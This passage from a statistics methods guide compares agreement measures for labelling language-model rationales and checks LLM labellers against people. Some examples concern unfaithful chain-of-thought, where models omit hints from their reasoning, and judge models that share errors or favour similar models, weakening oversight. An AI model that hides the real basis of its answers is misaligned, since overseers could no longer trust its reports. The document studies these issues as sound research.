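and an AC1 of 0.94 for the 125 people. In Young's data, the more lopsided labels for unethical-information hints raise kappa's baseline but lower AC1's, from 33% for grader hints to 27%. AC1 is therefore 0.76 for unethical information and 0.71 for grader hints, which reverses the order that kappa gives.

In *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, Vach and Gerke (2023) object that AC1's estimate of chance agreement, 2π(1 − π), is the probability that two unrelated raters who each answer yes at rate π would disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. For a given percent agreement, it rises as the labels become more lopsided, even though chance agreement becomes more likely. In their example, two raters each answer yes for 90% of cases and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible with those rates. Kappa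 is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

Gwet's own example has the same feature. One rater answered yes for 123 of the 125 people and the other for 120, so they had to agree on at least 118. They agreed on exactly that many, because they never both answered no for the same person. It is hard to see why these ratings should intuitively count as reliable, unless the only question is how often the labels match.

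Gwet also ran simulations in which 95% of people had the trait and the raters seldom guessed. When each rater guessed 5% of the time, kappa fell 32% to 39% below the true reliability on average, while AC1 was within 1%. Vach and Gerke reply that AC1 unsurprisingly came closer, because Gwet defined the true value within the framework that produced AC1. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* has a similar problem. It favours AC1, but its benchmark is G, a statistic that equals 2pₒ − 1 for two categories. G depends only on percent agreement, so closeness to G can't show whether a statistic should take prevalence into account.

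Kappa's defenders accept that it falls when one label dominates but don't regard this as a defect. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) cites Kraemer and colleagues, who reply to Gwet that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when the subjects are nearly all alike. With the two labellers who are right 90% of the time, the second confirms 82% of the texts that the first flags when half the texts cite a reason, but only 36% when 5% of them do. The labels are then much less dependable for a researcher who wants to study texts that cite the reason. Kappa falls from 0.64 to 0.25, while AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.76.

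Kappa seems the better choice for labelled rationales, because a language model could realistically answer yes regardless of the text. If two judges each answered yes for a random 95% of texts, they would agree 90.5% of the time. Kappa would be 0, but AC1 would be about 0.90, because Gwet's model assumes that guesses split evenly between yes and no. AC1 is easier to defend for trained people who rarely guess. Researchers should choose the statistic before seeing the labels, since switching to AC1 after a low kappa will nearly always produce a larger number.

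### Partial credit for ordered labels

Some labels have a natural order, such as "not mentioned", "mentioned" and "claimed as the basis of the decision". Ordinary kappa counts every mismatch equally. Weighted kappa, which Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced, gives partial credit for near misses. A common choice is quadratic weights, for which *PrivDev* (2026) gives the formula:

credit = 1 − (distance between the labels ÷ largest possible distance)²

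The researcher adds up the credit over all the texts to get the observed agreement, calculates the expected agreement the same way, and puts both into the usual formula.

Landis and Koch's data show how much the credit matters. Two neurologists classified 149 patients in Winnipeg as having certain, probable, possible or doubtful multiple sclerosis, with "doubtful" also covering patients who did not have it. The Winnipeg neurologist called 56% of the cases certain, and a colleague from New Orleans called only 30% certain. The same counts give the following results:

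| Credit for mismatches | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 28.0% | 0.21 |
| Full credit for certain versus probable | 68.5% | 53.1% | 0.33 |
| Linear: ⅔ for one step, ⅓ for two | 75.4% | 60.3% | 0.38 |
| Quadratic: 8/9 for one step, 5/9 for two | 87.5% | 73.6% | 0.52 |

None of these values is correct in general. If a certain and a probable diagnosis lead to the same treatment, full credit for that mismatch makes sense. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* reports a quadratic kappa of 0.912 on one ordered scale, where the raters' disagreements were all between levels 2 and 3. It calls these mismatches minor differences in calibration, which is reasonable as long as no conclusion depends on the line between those two levels.

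Conclusions about rationales often depend on the distinction between two adjacent labels. With the three statuses above, quadratic weights give three-quarters credit when one labeller says a factor is only mentioned and the other says it is the basis of the decision. A high weighted kappa could therefore hide serious disagreement about whether decisions depend on the factors mentioned. Weighted kappa also makes no sense for labels without an order, such as fairness, duty and self-interest.

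### Several labellers and missing labels

Cohen's kappa needs two labellers who have both labelled every text. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of labellers and doesn't require each of them to label everything. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

In an invented example, three people label five rationales, but some labels are missing:

| Rationale | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
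|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | – |
| 3 | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | – | no |
| 5 | – | yes | – |

Rationale 5 is excluded because it has only one label, which can't be compared with another. That leaves ten labels, six yes and four no. For each label, the researcher calculates the share of the other labels on the same rationale that differ from it, then averages these shares over the ten labels. Only the two labels on rationale 4 differ, so each has a share of 1, and the observed disagreement is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the ten would differ, which is 2 × (6/10) × (4/9) ≈ 0.53. Alpha is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.53, or about 0.63.

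Other versions of alpha count near misses as partial agreement when labels are ordered. If one rationale can have several codes, the simplest approach is to calculate alpha for each code separately, as a yes-or-no label. Missing labels still need to be explained, because alpha will be too high if labellers skipped the texts they found hard, and the calculation won't show this.

Alpha treats the labellers as interchangeable and calculates expected disagreement from their pooled labels, whereas kappa uses each labeller's own rate. The two statistics are nearly equal when the labellers have similar rates, as with grader hints, where both are 0.42. For sycophancy hints, kappa is 0.06 but alpha is −0.18, because alpha counts the whole difference in strictness as disagreement.

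Kappa can be higher when labellers differ in strictness. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves that, for a given percent agreement, kappa is higher when the labellers' totals for each label differ than when they are similar. Suppose two labellers both answer yes for 70 of 100 texts, both answer no for ten, and disagree on 20. If the disagreements split evenly, kappa is 0.38. If the first labeller answered yes in all 20, kappa is 0.41. Alpha is 0.38 in both cases, so it is the better statistic when the labellers are supposed to be interchangeable, for instance when each of several people labels a different part of the data. Kappa is more suitable for comparing two particular classifiers, as long as the report also gives the difference in their rates of yes answers.

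### A confidence interval for 100 texts

Researchers often check agreement on about 100 texts. A sample with the proportions of Young's grader table would contain about 70 texts with two yes labels, 11 with a yes from the panel alone, 8 with a yes from Sonnet alone and 11 with two no labels. Agreement is 81% and kappa is 0.42. An approximate standard error for kappa is

SE = √(pₒ(1 − pₒ) ÷ n) ÷ (1 − pₑ) = √(0.81 × 0.19 ÷ 100) ÷ (1 − 0.674) ≈ 0.12

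The 95% confidence interval for kappa extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from 0.18 to 0.65. The formula used for this standard error ignores the uncertainty in the expected agreement. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, found that earlier formulas tended to give standard errors that were too large, and derived a valid one for large samples. Their formula gives a standard error of 0.11 here and an interval from 0.20 to 0.64, which is still very wide. The interval for percent agreement is about 72% to 87%. Halving the width of these intervals takes a sample of about 400 texts.

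Rare labels increase the uncertainty. In Gwet's simulations with 100 people, 95% of whom had the trait, kappa's standard deviation across samples was about 0.16, compared with 0.03 for AC1. With only 20 people, the usual formula put kappa's variance at about a fifth of its real value, so a confidence interval based on it would be far too narrow. Some researchers prefer AC1 because it varies less, but this alone doesn't make it more informative, since a statistic that stayed near 0.9 for both careful and careless labellers would also vary very little.

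These intervals also assume that the texts are independent. If the 100 rationales are ten responses to each of ten prompts, a borderline phrase that recurs in all the responses to one prompt can produce ten disagreements, and the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals indicate. The researcher can account for this by resampling whole prompts at random many times, recalculating kappa each time, and taking the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. With only ten prompts this range will be rough, which is another reason to draw the sample from many prompts.

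The labellers should also work separately. *The kappa statistic in reliability studies* (2005) lists non-independent ratings among the things that can affect kappa, along with prevalence and differences in how often the labellers use each label. If the second labeller can see the first one's labels, some of the agreement may come from copying.

### The Landis and Koch bands

Many papers translate kappa into words, usually with a scheme from Landis and Koch. They called negative values poor agreement, values from 0 to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They offered these bands as benchmarks for discussing the multiple sclerosis data and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". They gave no evidence that labels with a kappa of 0.61 are good enough for any particular purpose.

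Young uses these bands, so agreement is "slight" for sycophancy hints and "moderate" for grader hints. But given the classifiers' yes rates, kappa for sycophancy could not have exceeded 0.06, so agreement would have been "slight" even if the classifiers had matched on as many texts as those rates allowed. For the sample of 100 texts, the interval from 0.20 to 0.64 covers all of "fair" and "moderate" and the low end of "substantial".

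The bands are even less suitable for AC1, which is usually higher than kappa on the same data. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). Vach and Gerke argue against applying the bands to AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same advice.

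The level of agreement needed depends on what the labels are for. Labels that are too unreliable for identifying individual rationales may still be good enough to show that one model cites fairness far more often than another. A researcher should therefore state how much disagreement would change the conclusion and compare the observed disagreement with that amount.

### Agreement on each category

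A single figure can hide the category on which the labellers disagree. For a yes-or-no label, agreement on yes is

2 × (both yes) ÷ (yes labels from the first labeller + yes labels from the second)

and agreement on no has the same form. It is the share of all the yes labels, or all the no labels, that the other labeller matched. Young's counts give these results:

| Hint | Percent agreement | Kappa | Largest possible kappa | Agreement on yes | Agreement on no |
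|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.5% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 71% | 11% |
| Consistency | 50.9% | 0.11 | 0.40 | 53% | 49% |
| Metadata | 70.7% | 0.36 | 0.79 | 78% | 58% |
| Grader | 80.8% | 0.42 | 0.91 | 88% | 54% |
| Unethical information | 82.3% | 0.35 | 0.67 | 89% | 45% |

The last two rows help explain the disagreement between kappa and AC1. The classifiers agreed about equally well on "yes" for the two hints, but better on "no" for grader hints. In a test of faithfulness, "no" is usually the more important label, because it marks the rationales that leave out the hint. The labels for grader hints are more dependable for finding those rationales, as kappa suggests, but the two sets are about equally good for finding rationales that acknowledge the hint.

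The sycophancy row also shows that percent agreement would be a poor measure of how well the classifiers agree on the silent rationales. Only 11% of the "no" labels across both classifiers had a match, since Sonnet gave 937 and the panel gave 56. A researcher selecting unfaithful rationales for closer reading would get very different sets from the two classifiers.

With a longer list of codes, agreement should be calculated separately for each code. If two labellers each apply a code to 2% of rationales but never to the same ones, they still agree on 96% of the texts, because both leave the code off the rest. Pooling results across hints can also hide differences between them. Young's overall kappa is 0.28, but no single hint has a kappa near that, and the overall figure would change if the study had included more sycophancy hints.

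If each text gets exactly one code, the full table has a row for each code from the first labeller and a column for each code from the second. It shows which codes the labellers confuse, which can differ between tables with the same kappa. Forty disagreements between "social norms" and "surveys or experts" suggest that the two codes overlap, which merging them would fix, whereas forty scattered across the table suggest vague texts or careless labelling.

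A full table also lets readers calculate whichever statistic they prefer. Young reported percent agreement, kappa and McNemar's test, along with the four counts for each hint. Readers can use those counts to calculate AC1, alpha, the maximum kappa and the agreement on each category, which they couldn't do from kappa alone.

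## Checking the labels with a second model and with people

A second language model can label the same rationales quickly and cheaply, and researchers often report its agreement with the first as evidence that the labels are sound. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) collected 31,949 rationales from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, had two models label a random 10%, and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. They also concluded that the reasoning was "instrumental" to the players' decisions. That conclusion needs separate evidence, because the kappa measures only agreement on the labels.

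### One kappa for two questions

Models from OpenAI and Google competed with programmed strategies such as Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Models from Anthropic joined in the last of the seven tournaments. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, depending on the tournament, and the prompt stated this probability. The models wrote their reasoning before their move.

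The labelling models gave each of 3,194 rationales two labels. The first recorded whether the rationale referred to the remaining rounds or the chance of the match ending ("explicit", "implicit" or "none"). The second recorded whether it stated a hypothesis about the type of opponent.

The figure of 0.79 does not match the appendix, which gives a kappa of 0.75 for the first question, with 84.0% agreement, and 0.60 for the second, with 86.6% agreement. On the second question, the Gemini labeller answered yes for 73.0% of rationales and the Claude labeller for 85.5%. Payne and Alloui-Cros read a sample of the disagreements and found that Gemini required an explicit guess about the opponent's type, while Claude accepted any reasoning that responded to the opponent's moves. The published rates imply that Claude answered yes and Gemini no in about 97% of the disagreements, so the two models were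 largely applying different definitions.

The labellers' disagreements affect the findings because the main comparisons use only rationales on which both agreed. For opponent modelling, this excludes the roughly 13% that Claude accepted and Gemini rejected, leaving a "no" group that hardly refers to the opponent's behaviour. When OpenAI's models did not model the opponent, they always cooperated and never retaliated against a defection. The paper calls the second result "compelling evidence" that modelling minds is important to the models' strategy. But a model that retaliates will usually mention the defection, and Claude counted any such response as modelling. Few retaliations could therefore end up in the "no" group, so the result partly follows from the definition. It is also based on only about 23 rationales.

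The paper misprints the names of the labelling models, but they appear to be Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, which also played in the tournaments. A description of the published data mentions a "hand-coded sample", but the paper reports no comparison with labels from people. Some of the counts also conflict. According to the text, Gemini attended to the time horizon in 94% of its rationales, but the counts for the separate conditions add up to 70%.

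### The evidence that the reasoning was instrumental

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the rationale is the decision process made visible, because the model produces the reasons and the move in a single text. But writing the reasons before the move doesn't establish that they influenced it, since the probes described earlier showed that a model can settle on an answer before it writes any reasons.

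The paper also relies on correlations between what the models wrote and what they did. When Gemini mentioned the time horizon, it cooperated less than when it didn't in the 25% tournaments (62.5% against 81.6%) and about as often in the 10% tournaments (87.2% against 85.3%). In a tournament that kept reintroducing a random player, it cooperated far more when it mentioned the horizon (93.4% against 13.6%, though only 22 rationales lacked a mention). The match history could produce all of these patterns. After a run of defections, for example, a model might write only about its opponent and also defect, without the text affecting the move. The paper argues that a model writing justifications after choosing its moves would have no reason to change their style in response to events. But such a model would have a reason, because it reads the same history when it writes them.

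Two rationales contained mistakes that supported the model's move. With a 75% chance of ending after each round, a match lasts 1.33 rounds on average. In one rationale, Gemini miscalculated this as four rounds, wrote that four was enough to build trust, and cooperated. Of the 146 labelled rationales from that tournament, it was the only one that mentioned the horizon and ended in cooperation. In another match, an OpenAI model's rationale misstated its opponent's defection as cooperation, and the model cooperated in return. The mistakes may have caused the moves, but a model already likely to cooperate could also have produced a mistake that fit its choice. A researcher could test this by correcting "four rounds" to 1.33 and having Gemini continue from there many times, and by inserting the error into the other 145 rationales.

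The strongest evidence in the study comes from changing the prompt. As the chance of ending rose from 10% to 75%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell from 85.2% to 2.2%. Each tournament ran once, and the mix of opponents changed as successful strategies multiplied, but such a large drop makes it likely that the stated probability affected Gemini's choices. The study didn't test whether writing about the probability had any effect. GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate rose from 87.6% to 95.7% over the same range, even though some of its rationales mentioned the 75% chance.

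### What agreement proves about accuracy

If two labellers disagree about a rationale, at least one of them is wrong, assuming the codebook allows only one correct label. With a yes-or-no label, exactly one is wrong, so

average error = ½ × disagreement + share of texts that both get wrong

Suppose two labellers each answer yes for half the texts and their kappa is 0.79. They then agree on 89.5% of texts and disagree on 10.5%. One of them must be wrong wherever they disagree, so their average accuracy is at most 94.75%. Their agreement doesn't set a useful minimum for accuracy, because they could both be wrong on any share of the texts where they agree, and agreement alone doesn't distinguish those texts from the ones they both got right.

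The cap depends on disagreement, so kappa alone isn't enough to calculate it. For the opponent-modelling labels, 13.4% disagreement limits average accuracy to 93.3%.

How many errors stay hidden depends on how far the labellers fail on the same texts. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models that judge whether claims are true, and the same algebra works for any yes-or-no label. If the error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then

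share both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both labellers fail on exactly the same texts. The following combinations, for two equally accurate labellers, all produce 10.5% disagreement and a kappa of 0.79:

| Accuracy of each labeller | Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Share of one labeller's errors that the other exposes |
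|---|---|---|---|
| 94.4% | 0 | 0.3% | 94% |
| 90% | 0.42 | 4.8% | 53% |
| 80% | 0.67 | 14.8% | 26% |
| 70% | 0.75 | 24.8% | 18% |

Shared errors also raise kappa. The two labellers in the earlier example, each right 90% of the time with unrelated errors, had a kappa of 0.64 when the labels split evenly. If their errors had a correlation of 0.42, kappa would rise to 0.79, although neither labeller would be more accurate. A researcher who chooses the pair of models with the highest kappa may be choosing the pair with the most similar mistakes.

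### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set, with mostly ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This measure is relevant when labellers choose from a long list of codes, but not when labels are yes or no, because two wrong answers then always match.

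Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied judgements closer to labelling. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

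effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, there would probably be fewer than one such item. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time. A majority vote scored 72.0%, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). On two other datasets, the best model beat the vote. People disagree about many of these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings, but the same is true of many rationales.

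*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when models judged which of two responses was better. The five best judges agreed with one another (kappa 0.46) more than with people (0.28). When one of them was wrong, another was also wrong 69% of the time, compared with an overall error rate of 38%. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed.

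The usual remedy is to take the second model from a different family, but this helped little in two studies. Mikhailov and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.30 for pairs of judges from the same family and 0.29 for other pairs. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes to read from a model's activations whether a claim was true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. In the formula, the share of joint errors depends on each labeller's error rate as well as on the correlation, so an unrelated but less accurate labeller can leave as many errors undetected as a similar but more accurate one.

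A labeller may also treat texts differently when they come from models similar to itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judge models mark the answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for the models' real accuracy. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Marking an answer as correct is a different task from labelling a reason, but a similar bias could affect studies that compare Gemini with other players and use Gemini as a labeller.

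None of these experiments measured shared errors in labelling rationales, so their figures can't be used to correct such labels. But they make a correlation of around 0.4 plausible, and at that level a second model would miss almost half of the errors of a labeller with 90% accuracy.

### When a second model is still useful

Disagreements between models are worth reading because each one contains an error or exposes an unclear definition. The 424 disagreements about opponent modelling showed that the question combined reacting to the last move with having a theory about the opponent. It would have been better to split the question into two codes and relabel than to drop the disputed rationales. Dropping them leaves an easier set of texts, on which the labels look better than they are across the whole dataset.

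Comparing two models' answers can prove that they share some errors, without any human labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about two opposite statements in separate calls. A model that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both statements, they share an error. In the paper's example, both models accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also accept the true one. The check finds those six. It misses the other four, where both models reject the true statement, because without labels those answers look the same as correct ones.

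A researcher could adapt this by asking two judges whether a rationale gives retaliation as a reason and, separately, whether it gives no such reason. The result would be a lower bound on the errors the judges share. A low result would not show that shared errors are rare, because a judge trained to be consistent rarely contradicts itself, even if it is often wrong.

Asking the judge to explain its labels is also a weak check. Mikhailov and colleagues had people read judges' explanations and work out which response each one favoured. When the verdict was wrong, the explanation supported it in 87% of cases and supported the correct verdict in only 2%. A reader therefore can't tell from a coherent explanation alone that the label is wrong.

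### Human labels that answer a different question

*Follow the Norm*, the study of models trained on ordinary or inverted social rules, used both models and people as labellers, but for different purposes. GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16,362 responses on four dimensions without knowing which model had written them. Nguyen and colleagues report these weighted kappas:

| Dimension | Kappa between the two judges |
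|---|---|
| Whether the response follows or breaks the norm | 0.85 |
| Correctness relative to a reference norm | 0.75 |
| How explicit and consistent the stated position is | 0.47 |
| Whether the stated rule matches the chosen action | 0.25 |

Some of the paper's conclusions depend on the dimensions in the last two rows. The finding that models trained on inverted rules justify themselves most explicitly relies on the third dimension. Both judges' scores show this pattern, which gives the finding some further support. The finding that 63.4% of the inverted Llama model's responses were wrong but internally consistent also depends on the fourth dimension, on which the judges barely agreed. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low kappa to different thresholds for partial coherence. Mismatches between rule and action were also rare in some conditions, which tends to lower kappa.

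Two of the researchers separately sorted 540 rationales into safety compliance, moral principle, self-interest and incoherence, without knowing the experimental condition. Their agreement was high, with kappas of 0.77 to 0.84, but the judges scored different dimensions. The researchers acknowledge that the human coding complements the judges "rather than validating" them. The human labels support the broad result that training on inverted rules produced more self-interested justifications. But the human kappas aren't evidence for the judges' scores, because nobody compared a person's score with a judge's score on the same dimension.

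### Designing a check with people

To validate a classifier, people have to apply the same codebook to the same texts and answer the same question. They should not see the classifier's label or explanation. The researcher should also hide which model wrote each text and which experimental condition it came from, and show the texts in random order. If the classifier's input left out the model's final choice, the people shouldn't see it either.

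At least two people should independently label each text, or a sizeable share of the texts. The agreement between their first labels measures how reliably people can apply the codebook. They can then discuss their disagreements and settle on reference labels, but the researcher should keep the original labels, because agreement after discussion doesn't measure reliability.

The choice of texts to check matters as much as the choice of people to check them. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied a model that received some evidence, a proposed answer and a rationale, and decided whether the evidence supported the answer. They changed only the rationale, for instance by replacing a name or a date with a wrong one. They then chose 50 cases for a human check, deliberately including many with corrupted rationales, both where the corruption had changed the model's verdict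 and where it had not. One annotator labelled the cases without seeing the model's verdict or which group each case came from.

| Group | Cases | Agreement between model and person |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted rationale, model withdrew its support | 20 | 95% |
| Corrupted rationale, model still gave its support | 10 | 10% |
| Original rationale | 10 | 90% |
| Harmless paraphrase | 10 | 80% |

The model and the annotator agreed on 74% of cases overall, with a kappa of 0.52, which might be considered moderate reliability, but they agreed on only one of the ten cases in which the model accepted a corrupted rationale. The annotator rejected the other nine outputs or called them unclear. With so few cases, the 95% interval for this 10% agreement rate runs from almost zero to about 45%. Even so, the model's acceptances in this group are clearly untrustworthy, and a random sample might have contained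 too few of them to reveal the problem.

An enriched sample like this can't estimate overall accuracy, because the researcher decided how many difficult cases to include. Zhang and Wu make the same point about their pooled figure. In the full experiment, the model gave its support in about half of the 800 corrupted cases, but the cases it supported made up only a third of the corrupted cases in the human check. If the checked cases are typical, agreement on corrupted rationales would be about 52% in the full experiment, not the 67% found in the check. To make such adjustments, a researcher has to record how many texts each group contains and how many of them people labelled.

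The safest design therefore combines a random sample, used to estimate overall performance, with extra texts from the groups most likely to contain errors. These groups include rationales that two models labelled differently, rationales that fall just short of a code's definition, and those with rare codes or surprising decisions. The sample should also cover every model that the study compares, as should the held-out texts for the codebook.

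The necessary sample size depends on the rarest label that matters. Suppose a classifier finds retaliation in 5% of 30,000 rationales. A random sample of 100 would contain only about five of those texts, too few to show whether the classifier is usually right about them. Having people label 100 texts that the classifier marked yes and 200 that it marked no would be more informative. If they find no missed cases among the 200, the true rate of missed cases could still plausibly be as high as 1.5% (3 ÷ n, for a sample of n texts with no errors). That would be about 430 missed cases among the 28,500 texts the classifier marked no, compared with the 1,500 it marked yes. A study that depends on the exact frequency of retaliation would need a larger sample.

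### Human agreement as a benchmark

People also disagree with each other, so a classifier can't reasonably be expected to match one person perfectly. The usual test compares the kappa between the classifier and a person with the kappa between two people. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, a study of how 14 models respond when a user challenges an answer. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 32,340 responses on four features. An expert labelled 320 of these, and a second expert independently labelled 100 of the 320.

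| Feature of the response | Kappa, judge and person | Kappa, two people |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the original claim | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Whose authority the response relies on | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| How it treats the user socially | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| What kind of support it offers | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The first feature is whether a response maintains, modifies, abandons or replaces the claim. The judge's kappa of 0.52 on this feature is close to the human kappa of 0.54, and Alnasser and colleagues take this as a sign that the distinctions are difficult for everyone. But they also report that, where the two experts agreed, the judge gave the same label in only 44.9% of cases, compared with 84% to 96% on the other three features. If the only problem were that the categories are hard to tell apart, the judge should have done better on texts that both experts found clear.

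The figures are hard to reconcile. The experts agreed on 69 of the 100 responses, so the judge matched their shared label on about 31. Even if the judge had also matched the first expert on all 31 responses where the experts disagreed, it would have agreed with that expert on only about 62 of the 100, yet the paper reports 70.9% agreement across the full 320. Either the 100 responses were unusually difficult for the judge or one of the figures is wrong.

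Merging "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced" raised the judge's agreement with the experts' shared label to 85.2%. The labels are therefore much better evidence that models kept some version of their claim in about 83% of responses than they are for the split into 65% unchanged and 18% modified. Similar kappas would not have revealed this difference, because a person and a judge can disagree with a third rater equally often but on different texts. Papers that compare kappas should also report the classifier's results on texts where people agree.

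In the second row, the judge agreed with the first expert more than the second expert did. This doesn't show that the judge is better than a person, because the two kappas come from different samples and the codebook in the judge's prompt may fit the first expert's understanding of the categories particularly well. When the judge is compared with only one person, we can't tell whether it is labeling correctly or matching that person's habits.

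Human labels need to be validated before they can serve as reference labels. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) argues that researchers have been quick to validate model judges by comparing them with human scores whose quality is uncertain. In a widely used dataset of summaries, people rated fluency on a five-point scale while comparing five summaries at once. Later studies tested model judges against these ratings but changed the definition of fluency, the scale or the number of summaries shown together. A high correlation would then be hard to interpret, because the people and the model were given different tasks.

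Mikhailov and colleagues had a single annotator label each comparison, with a later review. They acknowledge that they cannot measure agreement between people. Their judges' kappa of 0.28 with the human labels might mean the judges are poor or the preferences vary from person to person. A second set of human labels would help distinguish these explanations.

### Testing whether a model can replace a person

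*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns the comparison with people into a formal test. Several people label the same texts, and the test compares the model with each of them in turn:

1. Set one person aside and use the other people's labels as the standard.
2. Find the share of texts on which the person matches that standard at least as well as the model does, and the share on which the model does at least as well as the person.
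3. Test whether the person's advantage, the first share minus the second, is smaller than a margin ε.
4. Repeat for everyone. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

The margin allows for a model being cheaper than a person. In an invented example, Ana does at least as well as the model on 90% of texts, and the model does at least as well as Ana on 84%, which gives her an advantage of 6 percentage points. With a margin of 10 points, the model can still win against her if the sample is large enough to rule out a true advantage of 10 points or more. A model can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than most of the people, so the researcher should justify the margin before seeing the result.

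The design requires all the people to label the same texts. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement, so different people can label different texts. It tests whether agreement within a mixed group of people and a model is at most slightly worse than agreement within a group of people alone. About 100 texts are often enough. According to the paper, the result needs to be reported with the level of human agreement, because a model can match a group of people whose labels contain almost no information. The test also can't detect errors that the model shares with the people.

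Passing either test is a good reason to use the model in place of another coder from the same group, but it is weaker support for the frequencies that a study reports. A model labelling 30,000 texts may make errors at the same rate as a person labelling a few hundred. But if several people share the work, some of their individual biases may cancel out, while the model's biases can affect every text. If the model treats every polite reference to the opponent as a reason, the count for that reason will be too high however many rationales it labels.

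### Texts that contain a known reason

People and models may share a mistaken reading, so it helps to have some texts whose correct label doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A researcher can create these planted cases by writing or editing rationales to contain a known reason. For example, the researcher could add "and because my opponent would retaliate if I defected" to the rationale "I cooperate because it is fair". A second version could instead add "My opponent might retaliate, but that makes no difference to me." Both versions mention retaliation, but only the first presents it as a reason, so a classifier that applies the codebook should give them different labels for dependence.

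Changing one sentence at a time shows which distinction the classifier misses. Researchers can also use this method to create as many examples of a rare reason as they need. They should vary the wording and position of the planted sentences and add them to rationales from every model in the study, because a classifier may recognise a blunt statement at the end of a short text but miss a passing mention in a long trace.

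Zhang and Wu used a similar method, but planted errors instead of reasons in the rationales. Their results show how much the wording of the question can matter. On 100 questions from one dataset, the model first gave a single verdict on whether the output was supported. Corrupting the rationale changed that verdict in 34% or 35% of cases, depending on the type of corruption. When the model was then asked for separate verdicts on the answer, the rationale and the output as a whole, it identified the rationale as unfaithful to the evidence in 88% or 89% of cases. The model could detect most of the errors, but in the single verdict a correct answer had made up for a bad rationale. This is a good reason to ask a classifier about mention and dependence separately.

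The same planted errors changed a Qwen model's verdict in 75% to 77% of cases, a Claude model's in 28%, and DeepSeek-R1's in 2% to 8%. DeepSeek-R1 may have judged the answer from the evidence and ignored the rationale. That would make it robust in a question-answering system but useless for checking rationales.

Planted cases need checking too. Zhang and Wu inspected 48 corruptions written by a language model and found that 42 were valid. Of 50 paraphrases meant to preserve the meaning, 36 did so strictly and seven more made only minor changes. If a researcher had assumed that all of these cases were correct, a classifier that labeled the faulty ones correctly would have been marked wrong. People who don't know the intended label should therefore read the planted texts, and the researcher should repair or discard any that don't contain what they were meant to.

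A classifier that fails on clear planted rationales is not ready for use, but one that passes may still do worse on natural ones. Natural rationales are usually vaguer, and a language model that writes the test texts may use phrases that a similar model easily recognises. The error rates used to correct a study's results should therefore come from a human-labelled sample of the study's own texts.

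## Correcting results for labelling errors

A classifier lowers the reported rate when it misses rationales that cite a reason, and raises it when it flags rationales that don't. Sensitivity is the share of rationales citing the reason that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of the other rationales that it leaves unflagged.

Even a fairly good classifier can make a rare reason look much more common than it is. Suppose 260 of 10,000 rationales cite retaliation, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.92. It correctly labels 221 of the 260, but it also wrongly labels 8% of the other 9,740, or about 779, as citing retaliation. More than three-quarters of the roughly 1,000 positive labels are therefore wrong, and a researcher who counts them all reports a rate of 10% when the true rate is 2.6%.

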